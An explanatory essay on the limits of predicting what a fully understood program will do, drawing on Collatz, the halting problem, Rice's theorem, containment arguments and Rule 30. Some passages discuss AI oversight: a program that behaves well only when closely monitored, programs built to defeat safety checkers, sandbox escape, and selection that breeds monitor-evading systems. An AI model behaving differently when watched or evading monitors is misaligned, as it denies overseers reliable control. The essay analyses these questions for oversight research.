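# Whether an overseer who fully understands a program can foresee what running it for a long time will do

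## What does it mean to understand a program fully, and what is left to predict?

A computer program is a finite list of instructions. A person can know every instruction, and why each one is there, and still be unable to say what the program will do if it runs for a long time. Logicians, physicists and philosophers have long studied this gap between understanding a mechanism and foreseeing its results. It now bears on the oversight of AI systems, since anyone deciding whether to let such a system run would like to know beforehand what would result. The gap has several unrelated causes, which are easy to confuse. Some would defeat any forecaster, while others affect only a forecaster whose computer is slow or whose measurements are rough.

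### The Collatz rule

A small example from arithmetic is a procedure that the German mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937. It starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It then repeats this with each result. The procedure fits in a line or two of code, and a schoolchild can understand all of it.

The procedure reaches 1 in 10 steps from 26 and in 18 steps from 28. From 27 it takes 111 steps, though nothing obvious sets 27 apart from its neighbours. The sequence from 27 begins 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, 47, then drifts upward with many reversals and peaks at 9,232 on step 77 before reaching 1.

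The Collatz conjecture is the claim that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A counterexample would have to climb without limit or fall into a loop that misses 1, and nobody has found one. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports a search on European supercomputers that confirmed the claim for every start up to 2^71, or about 2.4 billion trillion. The search took 12,395 years of processor time and a further 159 years on graphics chips. By 7 November 2026 the limit had risen to 2075 × 2^60, according to *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* (Barina, 2026). These checks don't prove the conjecture, because a claim can hold for a long run of numbers and then fail. The Pólya conjecture, an older guess about prime factors, passes every test below 906,150,257 and fails there.

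Any statement that a mathematical problem is open now needs a date. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Collatz conjecture seems to be open still. Evans (2026) introduced it as "easy to state, hard to prove" in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column of 26 November.

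Understanding the rule makes some predictions possible. Any number above 1 that is one more than a multiple of four drops below its starting value in three steps. Such a number has the form 4a + 1, tripling it and adding one gives 12a + 4, and halving that twice gives 3a + 1. This proves something about infinitely many starting numbers without running any of them. Understanding the rule also saves work. Barina tests numbers in ascending order and stops testing each one as soon as it falls below its start, because every smaller number has already passed. But whether 3a + 1 goes on to reach 1 depends on a, and the general question remains open. The running time is also hard to guarantee. Elsenhans found a method by which a standard PC can check a single start with a billion digits, and noted that a rigorous proof of the running time seen in practice would imply the Collatz conjecture. Guaranteeing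 in advance how long the check will take on every start is therefore at least as hard as settling the conjecture.

### Programs, overseers and three kinds of knowledge

The Collatz rule, written as code, is a program. Its *state* is everything the machine must hold in memory to continue, in this case the current number. Its *input* is whatever comes in from outside, in this case only the starting number. A program is *deterministic* if the same state and input always lead to the same next state, as they do here. Theorems about programs in general are usually about *Turing machines*, the idealised computers that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and a head that moves along it, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. It is very slow, but given enough time and tape it can compute anything an ordinary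 computer can, so any limit on what Turing machines can compute also applies to ordinary computers.

An *overseer* is a person or system that decides whether to start a program, let it continue or change it. A *predictive overseer* decides by forecasting the consequences of running the program. Not all oversight depends on such forecasts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, asks instead that an overseer be at least as well informed as the program it oversees.

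*Full understanding* of a program has three components: the code itself, with any numbers stored alongside it; a grasp of what each part does and why; and the program's *causal history*, meaning the process that produced it. That history includes its designers' choices, the data that shaped it if it was trained, and whatever selection kept this version and discarded others. With Collatz, all three are easy to obtain together. With larger programs, someone can have one component without another. For example, anyone can download a language model whose maker has released its numbers, and so have the code and every stored value, with almost no idea what most of those values are for.

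People can be certain of a result without yet understanding the argument for it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Hindustan Times reported that two independent groups confirmed it a day later. But the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) also recounts that Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Collatz is the reverse case, because people understand the whole mechanism but do not know where it leads.

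Before asking what an overseer can foresee, we should distinguish a program's *behaviour* (its outputs) from its *consequences* (what those outputs cause). An episode from July 2026 shows how much the two can differ. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞*, reported that Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, announced on 25 July that he had refuted the Collatz conjecture with the help of AI. He had no counterexample, only a Lean proof that one exists, which Lean's kernel (the component that checks proofs) had accepted. When he rechecked the work, he found that the same method would make Lean accept a plain falsehood. The release note for the repaired version (Lean, 2026) confirms that a program could make the kernel wrongly accept a proof of any theorem.

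The kernel accepted the file. Someone who fully understood the kernel, including its flaw, could have predicted this behaviour from the code and the file alone. The consequences were a public claim, its withdrawal, a bug report on 28 July and a repair that the developers began about an hour later. These depended on what Kumar and others chose to do, so no one could have predicted them just by reading the kernel. A predictive overseer has to forecast consequences, so even a perfect forecast of behaviour would not be enough.

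### Laplace's intellect and what it takes for granted

The classic statement that complete knowledge brings complete foresight is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an essay first published in 1814. The French mathematician imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. If it could also analyse all these data, he wrote, "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

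Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intellect. The passage leads into a book about probability, which he considered partly a measure of our ignorance. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) emphasises this and interprets him as dividing prediction into laws, data and computing power, any of which may be lacking. Laplace's own example of a successful prediction shows what each contributes. The astronomer Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it. After what Laplace calls immense calculations, he predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in about April 1759, and the comet returned roughly on time.

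The claim about the intellect rests on four assumptions, and each of them, once dropped, leaves a separate obstacle to foresight.

Clairaut's calculations illustrate why unlimited computing matters. Even with the right laws and perfect data, a forecaster may need so many steps of arithmetic that the event happens before the forecast is finished. Cleverer methods may reduce the number of steps, but perhaps hardly at all for some processes, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram called computationally irreducible.

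Laplace also assumes his intellect has exact data. Real measurements have errors, and in a chaotic system (one where small differences grow quickly) an error too small to detect will eventually ruin the forecast. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) lists chaos, computational complexity and quantum randomness among the standard modern objections to the idea, though it calls the quantum objection a bit unfair because Laplace was writing in 1814.

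Prediction also assumes that the forecaster has left nothing out. A program that takes messages from users or draws random numbers depends on things that are not in its code. A forecaster can also have the laws themselves slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices*, argue that this is a worse problem than imprecise data for anyone who has to act on a forecast. With a perfect model and imprecise data, a forecaster can give probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. If a nonlinear model differs even slightly from the system it represents, they hold, those probabilities are unreliable too.

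Laplace's last assumption, which he leaves unstated, is that the forecast has no effect on what it forecasts. This is safe for comets, but it fails for a bank whose customers hear a prediction that the bank will collapse. It can also fail for a program that receives the prediction as input and does the opposite. Turing used the same kind of contradiction in the halting problem to prove that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop.

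### The closed run

These obstacles call for different remedies. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a supposed limit on foresight would remain in a *closed run*, which has a known starting state, no randomness and no input after the start.

The overseer's data would be exact, because the state of a digital computer is a finite string of digits that can be copied without error, unlike the state of the atmosphere. By definition, no inputs would be missing as long as the hardware works as designed. People's reactions to a forecast would not affect the program's behaviour, because nothing they do can reach it once it has started, although their reactions will matter again when the question is about consequences. A program that contains a copy of its own forecaster is a harder case, since it can act contrary to the forecast without any outside message.

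An overseer who fully understands a program may still have to calculate what it will do. The Collatz procedure from a given starting number is a closed run, meaning that it takes no outside input, so calculation is all that remains. If the sequence reaches 1, running the program will eventually show it, but if the sequence grows forever, only a proof can establish that. The Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, requires more still because it covers infinitely many closed runs.

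### Uncertainty with all the facts in hand

It may seem odd to call an overseer uncertain about a closed run when the overseer lacks no information. Laplace had in mind uncertainty about missing facts. In one of his examples there are three urns, A, B and C, one filled with black balls and two with white, and the chance of drawing black from C is one third. If we learn that A holds white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if we then learn that B does too, drawing black from C becomes certain.

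It is easy to see that the product 48,271 × 69,621 ends in 1 and is below 3.5 billion, since the factors are below 50,000 and 70,000. Its thousands digit is harder to see, and before multiplying, a sensible person would give each of the ten digits about the same chance. After working out that the product is 3,360,675,291, the same person is sure that the digit is 5. The person learned no new fact about the world, because the answer already followed from the two numbers, but had to do the multiplication to find it. The earlier uncertainty was *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because one has not computed it. As Laplace observed, the most distant consequences in mathematics share the certainty of the principles behind them, but only someone who has derived a consequence can use that certainty. Textbook probability theory does not distinguish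 consequences one has derived from those one has not, since it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what one knows.

Belief in the Collatz conjecture is logical uncertainty on a larger scale. Barina mentions heuristic arguments in its favour as well as the computer searches. The best known argument assumes that odd and even steps occur like coin tosses. If so, each odd number in a sequence is on average about three quarters of the one before, and sequences should tend to shrink. This is a reasonable basis for a bet but not a proof, because the steps are not coin tosses. An overseer of a long closed run is in much the same position. They can hold well-founded probabilities about the result, but can improve them only by further calculation or argument, because inspecting the code again will reveal nothing new.

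How much of this applies to today's AI systems depends on how well anyone understands them, and nobody fully understands a large language model. Such a model is a program that produces text piece by piece through arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, which training has adjusted to fit a large body of writing. Its developers have the code and the numbers, and they know a good part of the causal history because they chose the training data and ran the training. They mainly lack knowledge of what the parts do, since researchers can explain some of the machinery but much of it is unexplained. Asking what a fully informed overseer could foresee is therefore partly a thought experiment about the best possible overseer. Any limit on that overseer also applies to every real one, but a forecast that overseer could make may be far beyond the ability of any existing laboratory or regulator.

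## Can a program be built that defeats every predictor?

In a closed run, the overseer needs only calculation to find the answer. But Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no program can take every other program with its input and correctly report what will happen. For any proposed predictor, the proof gives a way to construct a program on which that predictor fails.

### The halting problem

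No predictor H, given the text of a program and an input, can always finish its work and correctly answer "stops" or "runs forever". The proof takes four steps.

1. Write a new program, D. It takes the text of some program as input and runs H to find out what that program does when it receives its own text.
2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops at once.
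3. D is itself a program, so it has a text. Start D with that text as its input.
4. D now runs H on a question about the very run in progress. If H answers "stops", D loops forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.

A program can take its own text as input, as compilers routinely do when they compile their own source code. Adding a special rule for D to the predictor H does not help, because the patched predictor is a new program and the same method produces a new D that defeats it.

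Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that Turing's own version was slightly different but equivalent. He showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Kang and Kim also consider whether a learned predictor could succeed where a fixed rule fails. A statistical model proposes candidate answers, a checker tests each one, and the pair gives up after a set number of tries. They prove that if the underlying question is undecidable, the pair wrongly reports "no answer" in infinitely many cases, however well trained the model is, because training changes only the order in which it proposes candidates.

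A predictor can avoid error by not answering. Suppose H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever. Either answer about D would be wrong, so H never produces one, and D runs forever waiting for it. Anyone who knows that H makes no mistakes can therefore work out that D never stops, although H cannot. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this argument to safety checks. It describes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens a safe if it finds one. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, because the certificate would lead it to open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe and is in fact harmless. Pérez-Acle built one such program for each of four simple checkers and ran them for 100,000 steps, during which none was certified and none opened the safe.

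D contains a copy of H and defeats H in particular, but another predictor may well be right about D. If one predictor always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", one of them must be right. So no closed run defeats every predictor, although for every predictor there is a program that defeats it.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "gives the output 7 for at least one input". For any given property of this kind, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

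For any program M and input w, we can build a program N that runs M on w without showing anything, then outputs 7 if that run ever finishes. N therefore outputs 7 exactly when M stops on w, so a program that could always detect whether another program outputs 7 would solve the halting problem. With small changes, the proof works for any other property of this kind.

The theorem does not cover every question about a program. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Kang and Kim apply it to alignment but note that properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, remain decidable. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps is also decidable. Events during a run, such as an escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code), also fall outside the theorem if they leave no trace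 in the output, so Kang and Kim give a separate proof for them, again using the halting problem.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern a single method that must be right about every program, so they do not rule out knowing what a particular program will do. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which he still counted as an open problem in November 2026. The difficulty here comes from number theory. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but the halting problem would still be undecidable.

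A single program can, however, raise infinitely many questions if it accepts infinitely many inputs. An interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, is one fixed program, yet no method can determine for every input whether it will stop. An AI agent that writes and executes code resembles an interpreter in this respect. But once the starting state and the input are fixed, only one question remains, and the theorems give no reason to think it is unanswerable.

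What a program will do within a fixed number of steps is always decidable. To learn whether it opens the safe within a million steps, an overseer can run a copy in isolation for a million steps and look, though this may take as much computation as the run itself.

Limited memory has a similar effect. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it is deterministic and receives no further input, then within 2^n steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from then on. Kang and Kim accept that, strictly, Turing's theorem does not apply to such a machine, but they treat real systems as if it did because nobody could examine 2^n states. This is reasonable in practice, since 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. But it shows only that prediction by examining every state is impractical, and a better method could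 make prediction feasible.

Part of Turing's argument still applies to machines with finite memory. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs using up to m bits of memory must use more than roughly m bits. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself within its own m bits and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A program can't use this method to defeat an overseer that has much more memory than it does.

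To measure how often ordinary programs cause the trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine. About 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation, most within the first few steps. Among the programs whose behaviour he could determine, a 128-step test caught every one that performed the operation. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to defeat a checker, not from typical programs, but warns that random programs are no guide to deployed agents. A trained AI system is neither random nor written to defeat a particular checker, but it may become more like an adversarial program if developers repeatedly discard the versions that a monitor catches.

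### Do the theorems carry over to AI?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known attempt to apply these results to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a function, Harm, that decides whether running any given program on a given input will harm humans. They then define a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if that machine stops, executes an instruction that harms humans. Harm would have to decide whether any given machine stops, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine and would receive input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

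The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which the control strategy must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A gatekeeper who may also refuse harmless programs can contain every harmful one, if only by refusing everything. The paper also moves from the class of all programs to "a superintelligent machine", but undecidability for the class does not imply undecidability for any one machine. The result also does not hold for programs with finite memory or a finite run. Whether a given system with a given input does harm within a year is decidable in principle, although with an input as complex as the world, no real overseer could work out the answer, for reasons other than undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss methods that verify restricted classes of programs, but dismiss them as useless for a machine meant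 to help with epidemics or climate change. This is an engineering judgement that their theorem does not support.

A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, and the busy beaver is an example. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, out of all machines with the same number of states. In 2016 nobody knew which five-state machine was the champion, and nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the candidates. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each five-state machine stops, and proved that the longest run that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

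Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to derive undecidability from autonomy. In his account, an autonomous agent has internal states that its surroundings do not fully determine, generates some of its actions from its own logic, and can both read and change its environment. He argues that such an agent can use the environment as the tape of a Turing machine. He also argues that if the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, it can simulate any computation, and no method can answer every question about what it will eventually do.

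The three conditions are weak enough that a thermostat with a timer might meet them. The proof shows how to construct an agent of this kind that imitates a universal machine, but it does not follow that every such agent can do so. The proof depends on requiring the agent to achieve arbitrary goals and on giving it an environment with unlimited room. Azadi's own lemma implies that the behaviour of weaker machines, including those with bounded tape, is decidable, and he concedes that his framework often assumes unlimited resources. So this argument fails for finite memory too, and one could again find out what happens over a fixed number of steps by running the agent and its environment. Azadi does not apply the argument to AI, which in his view cannot have genuine autonomy.

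Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, stating that the halting problem makes perfect alignment mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems. In their experiments, language models debated ethical questions while other participants tried to change the models' opinions. Every debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns or 45 minutes, so anyone who had the models, the random draws and the human contributions could have found out how a debate would end by running it. The experiments concern how easily models influence one another, and undecidability plays no part in the results.

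The forum post *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* gives a more careful version of the argument and includes the obvious reply, that people build reliable calculators even though no method can tell of every program whether it will behave like one. The post responds by shifting the burden of proof to developers who want to guarantee safety. They should at least show that their system will not run arbitrary Turing machines in the course of its work, since its behaviour would otherwise be unpredictable. This demand is sensible, but the reason given for it is wrong. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still be certain what it will do with a program that prints the date. A safety guarantee depends on whether the developers can say anything definite about the programs the system will actually run.

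Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and propose building systems to which it does not apply. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size, so it always halts. If the input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs against a judge function, which decides whether each output is acceptable. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a harmless one for any it rejects. A network is no longer guaranteed to halt if it runs in a loop, as it does when a language model works as an agent. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter, or an equivalent built into the model, that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

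The proposal works, though its bounds matter more than its guarantee of halting. A program could take a number n, simulate some Turing machine for n steps, and misbehave if the machine has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves means solving the halting problem, because n has no upper limit. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the size of the input. They answer the objection that real computers are finite anyway by arguing that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need a larger one to check it, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for a scheme in which everything gets checked, but an overseer who needs to check only one program can stop after the first step, provided that the larger computer is affordable. They accept that halting does not make a system aligned, but with the input size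 fixed, it makes the question of whether the system is aligned decidable. They suggest a limit nearer 2^80 than 2^1,000,000 so that someone might be able to answer that question in practice.

### A device that does the opposite

The program D defeats only the predictor whose code it contains, but a physical device can defeat any predictor whose forecast is fed into it. One example is a lamp with a card reader. The lamp stays off if the card has "on" written on it and lights if the card has "off" written on it. A child can understand the whole mechanism, but every forecast fed into the lamp will be wrong, however it was made. The lamp needs almost no memory and finishes in a moment, so limits on memory and running time make no difference.

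Philosophers came to this puzzle through determinism. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical physics could not predict all its own future states, partly because a complete and current description of itself would have to include that description. In 1965 Michael Scriven argued similarly that someone who wants to be unpredictable, and who has the same data and calculating power as the predictor, can work out the prediction and then do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven assumes both parties have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the other person will do, including that person's calculation of the prediction, so the time each needs depends on the time the other takes. This objection doesn't apply to the lamp, which receives the forecast and has nothing to calculate.

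Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it. A predictor inside the universe is not guaranteed to be able to do this, because its forecasts are events there and can influence what they are about. Jenann Ismael (2019) likewise held that determinism does not imply that a universe could contain an oracle, a part of it that reliably announces what other parts will do. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues instead that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

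The lamp example suggests that they disagree less than it seems. Someone who understands the lamp can predict exactly what it will do with either card. The only thing they cannot do is write a true forecast on the card, because the lamp does the opposite of what the card says, and knowing more about the lamp would not change that. If they put "on" in the reader and write "off" on a slip of paper in their pocket, the slip is correct. The paradox does not rule out correct forecasts that are kept from the device.

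An overseer who acts on a forecast has more trouble keeping it private, because the action can reveal it. Suppose an overseer closely monitors only the programs it expects to misbehave, and one program behaves well only when closely monitored. If the overseer forecasts that this program will misbehave, it monitors the program closely, and the program behaves well. If it forecasts good behaviour, it doesn't monitor the program closely, and the program misbehaves. Either forecast turns out wrong, even though nobody told the program what the forecast was. The overseer can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional. "It will misbehave unless closely monitored" is true whatever the overseer does next, and is also more useful to know.

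### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, generalizes the argument so that it needs no cards or messages. He calls anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls an *inference device*. It has a set-up X, which includes the question being asked and the state of any apparatus, and an answer Y, which is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Both depend on the entire history of the universe. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?"

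Every device fails to infer at least one quantity, the opposite of its own answer. To infer it, the device would need a set-up in which it answers yes exactly when the opposite of its answer is yes. This is impossible, because the opposite is yes exactly when the device answers no.

Two devices, A and B, also cannot each infer the other's answer if every set-up of A can occur together with every set-up of B. If they could, A could be set up to answer whether B's answer is yes, and the two answers would always agree. B could be set up to answer whether A's answer is no, and the two answers would always differ. With both devices in those set-ups at once, their answers would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible. A universe therefore cannot contain two Laplacean intellects that know each other completely.

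Wolpert stresses that these limits hold even in a finite classical universe without chaos, and even for agents who can compute more than any Turing machine, so they survive the objections that defeat the halting arguments. But they are narrow. They cover questions tied to the device's own answer or to a rival predictor, and an overseer forecasting an ordinary program may never encounter them. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) reworks the result for controllers with finite resources and derives explicit resource bounds. It draws an analogy with compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run, whose designers restrict what programmers may write so that the compiler can guarantee certain properties in advance.

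### When people react to a published forecast

Crowds tend to adjust their behaviour by degrees, rather than reversing it completely as a lamp does. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this to show that a public forecast can be correct even though people respond to it. Simon wrote about elections, where publishing a poll need not spoil it, even though voters may flock to the candidate it shows ahead or rally to the one behind.

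Suppose some voters desert a candidate who looks too comfortable. If the published forecast of the candidate's share is p, the true share turns out to be 0.8 − 0.5p, so every extra ten points in the forecast cost the candidate five at the ballot box. A pollster who publishes 0.8 sees a result of 0.4, and one who publishes 0.4 sees 0.6. To be right, the pollster needs a forecast that equals its own result:

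p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533.

If the pollster publishes 53.3 per cent, the candidate receives 53.3 per cent. The pollster can also approach this figure by trial and error, publishing each result as the next forecast, as long as the voters keep reacting in the same way. This gives 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 and then 52.5 per cent, with the error halving each time.

Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If the result is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proves the same for several quantities forecast at once. The lamp has no such forecast because its reaction jumps. Even if the forecast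 is a probability, no figure matches the result when the device lights the lamp for any figure below one half and leaves it dark for any other. A real electorate's reaction also moves in small jumps, because voters come in whole numbers, but with many voters the mismatch between forecast and result can be tiny.

The pollster must know how voters will react to the forecast, which can be harder to learn than how they would have voted without a published forecast. There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that when a forecaster predicts that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, a share 3p² − 2p³ does so. Forecasts of 0, one half and 1 would all come true. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how depositors will react must choose which of these to publish, and that choice determines whether the bank survives.

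## Is there a faster way to learn what a program will do than running it?

Running a copy of a program to the end may take as long as the original run, so a forecaster who wants the answer sooner needs a shortcut. Some programs have one that takes very little computation, but for others that look almost the same, people have searched for decades without finding any.

### Two rules for a row of cells

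The standard examples are *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, a program updates a row of black and white cells step by step, and each cell's new colour depends only on the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight new colours, one for each colouring, and there are 2^8 = 256 *elementary* rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading each list as a binary number.

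Two of these rules can each be written on one line, with 1 for black and 0 for white. XOR gives 1 when two cells differ, and OR gives 1 when at least one is 1.

- Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right
- Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

From a single black cell, they produce these first eight rows:

```
    Rule 90              Rule 30

.......#.......      .......#.......
......#.#......      ......###......
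.....#...#.....      .....##..#.....
....#.#.#.#....      ....##.####....
...#.......#...      ...##..#...#...
..#.#.....#.#..      ..##.####.###..
.#...#...#...#.      .##..#....#..#.
#.#.#.#.#.#.#.#      ##.####..######
```

In Rule 90, a forecaster can skip steps. After two steps, each cell is the XOR of the cells two places to its left and two to its right. The cell's own earlier colour enters the calculation twice, once through each neighbour, and cancels out. For the same reason, after any power of two steps, a cell depends only on the two cells that many places to its left and right. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps cover a million steps. Starting from a single black cell, each jump doubles the number of black cells, so row 1,000,000 has exactly 128 of them among its 2,000,001 cells.

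A formula gives the color of any single cell directly. After t steps, the cell 2k places in from the left edge is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things from t, is odd. (Cells an odd number of places in are always white.) C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For the cell 128 places in after a million steps, k is 64. Its only binary 1 is in the 64s place, where a million also has a 1, so the cell is black. For the cell 256 places in, k is 128, and a million has a 0 in the 128s place, so that cell is white. This calculation compares at most twenty pairs of digits, whereas running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates.

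The column of cells directly below the starting cell in Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and nobody has found a comparable formula for it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, writes the rule as p + q + r + qr, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells and the new cell is the remainder after dividing the total by 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's, but the product prevents the cancellation that the shortcut depends on.

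### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps of computation. All three still seem to be open. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an amateur project's website, listed them as unsolved in October 2026.

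In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram reported a million cells of the centre column without repetition. By 2019 the count had reached a billion, still without repetition, and 500,025,038 of those cells were black. He had also tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column and found no regularity. But such evidence can mislead. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million.

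Less has been proved. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, uses a related idea to rule out the simplest kind of repetition. For any given right half of the starting row, exactly one left half keeps the centre white for ever, and unless the whole row is white, that left half contains infinitely many black cells. Keeping the centre black for ever also requires infinitely many black cells on the left. So if the starting row has finitely many black cells, the centre column can't settle on either colour. Condrey leaves open the next case, whether the column could end up alternating between the two colours.

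*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes one small family of shortcuts. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. In Rule 150, an automaton with four states can find the nth cell of the column beside the centre by reading the binary digits of n from the lowest upward, because the answer depends only on whether n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. For the centre column of Rule 30, any automaton that works this way needs at least 8,191 states. A short formula in the binary digits of n therefore looks unlikely, but larger automata and other methods remain possible.

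Some other cells in the same pattern can be predicted without simulating every row. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, computed the 121 rightmost diagonals that are not entirely white as far as row 2^40, which is more than a trillion rows down. This was possible because each diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats. But the centre cell of row n is n places in from the edge, and the periods grow quickly with distance from the edge. The 54th diagonal takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat. So even within a single run, whether a forecaster can get an answer faster than the simulation depends on which cell they are forecasting.

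Whether there is a faster way also depends on whether the forecast is about one run or an average over many. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if fair coin tosses set the colours of the starting row, every later cell is black with probability exactly one half. This is because the rule uses XOR to combine the left neighbour's colour with the other inputs, and XOR with a fair coin gives a fair coin. The result settles the long-run frequency for a typical random start, but not for the start with one black cell, which is a single run with no random input.

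Even if finding the nth cell takes at least n steps, there may be a much faster way to find it than running Rule 30 directly. A direct run takes about n² cell updates, so a method that needed only n steps would find the millionth cell in about a millionth as many steps. Wolfram knew of no method whose number of steps grows as a power of n lower than 2, though he expected that someone could improve on n² to some extent. His formal statement of the third question is stricter than the verbal one, since it requires every method to need more than any fixed multiple of n steps. A method that took exactly 5n steps would make the formal statement false, but the answer to the verbal question could still be yes.

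### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram suggested in the 1980s that many processes have no substantial shortcut. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than running those steps. In 1985 he argued that such processes are common in physics, and his 2002 book made the idea central to a general theory. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible.

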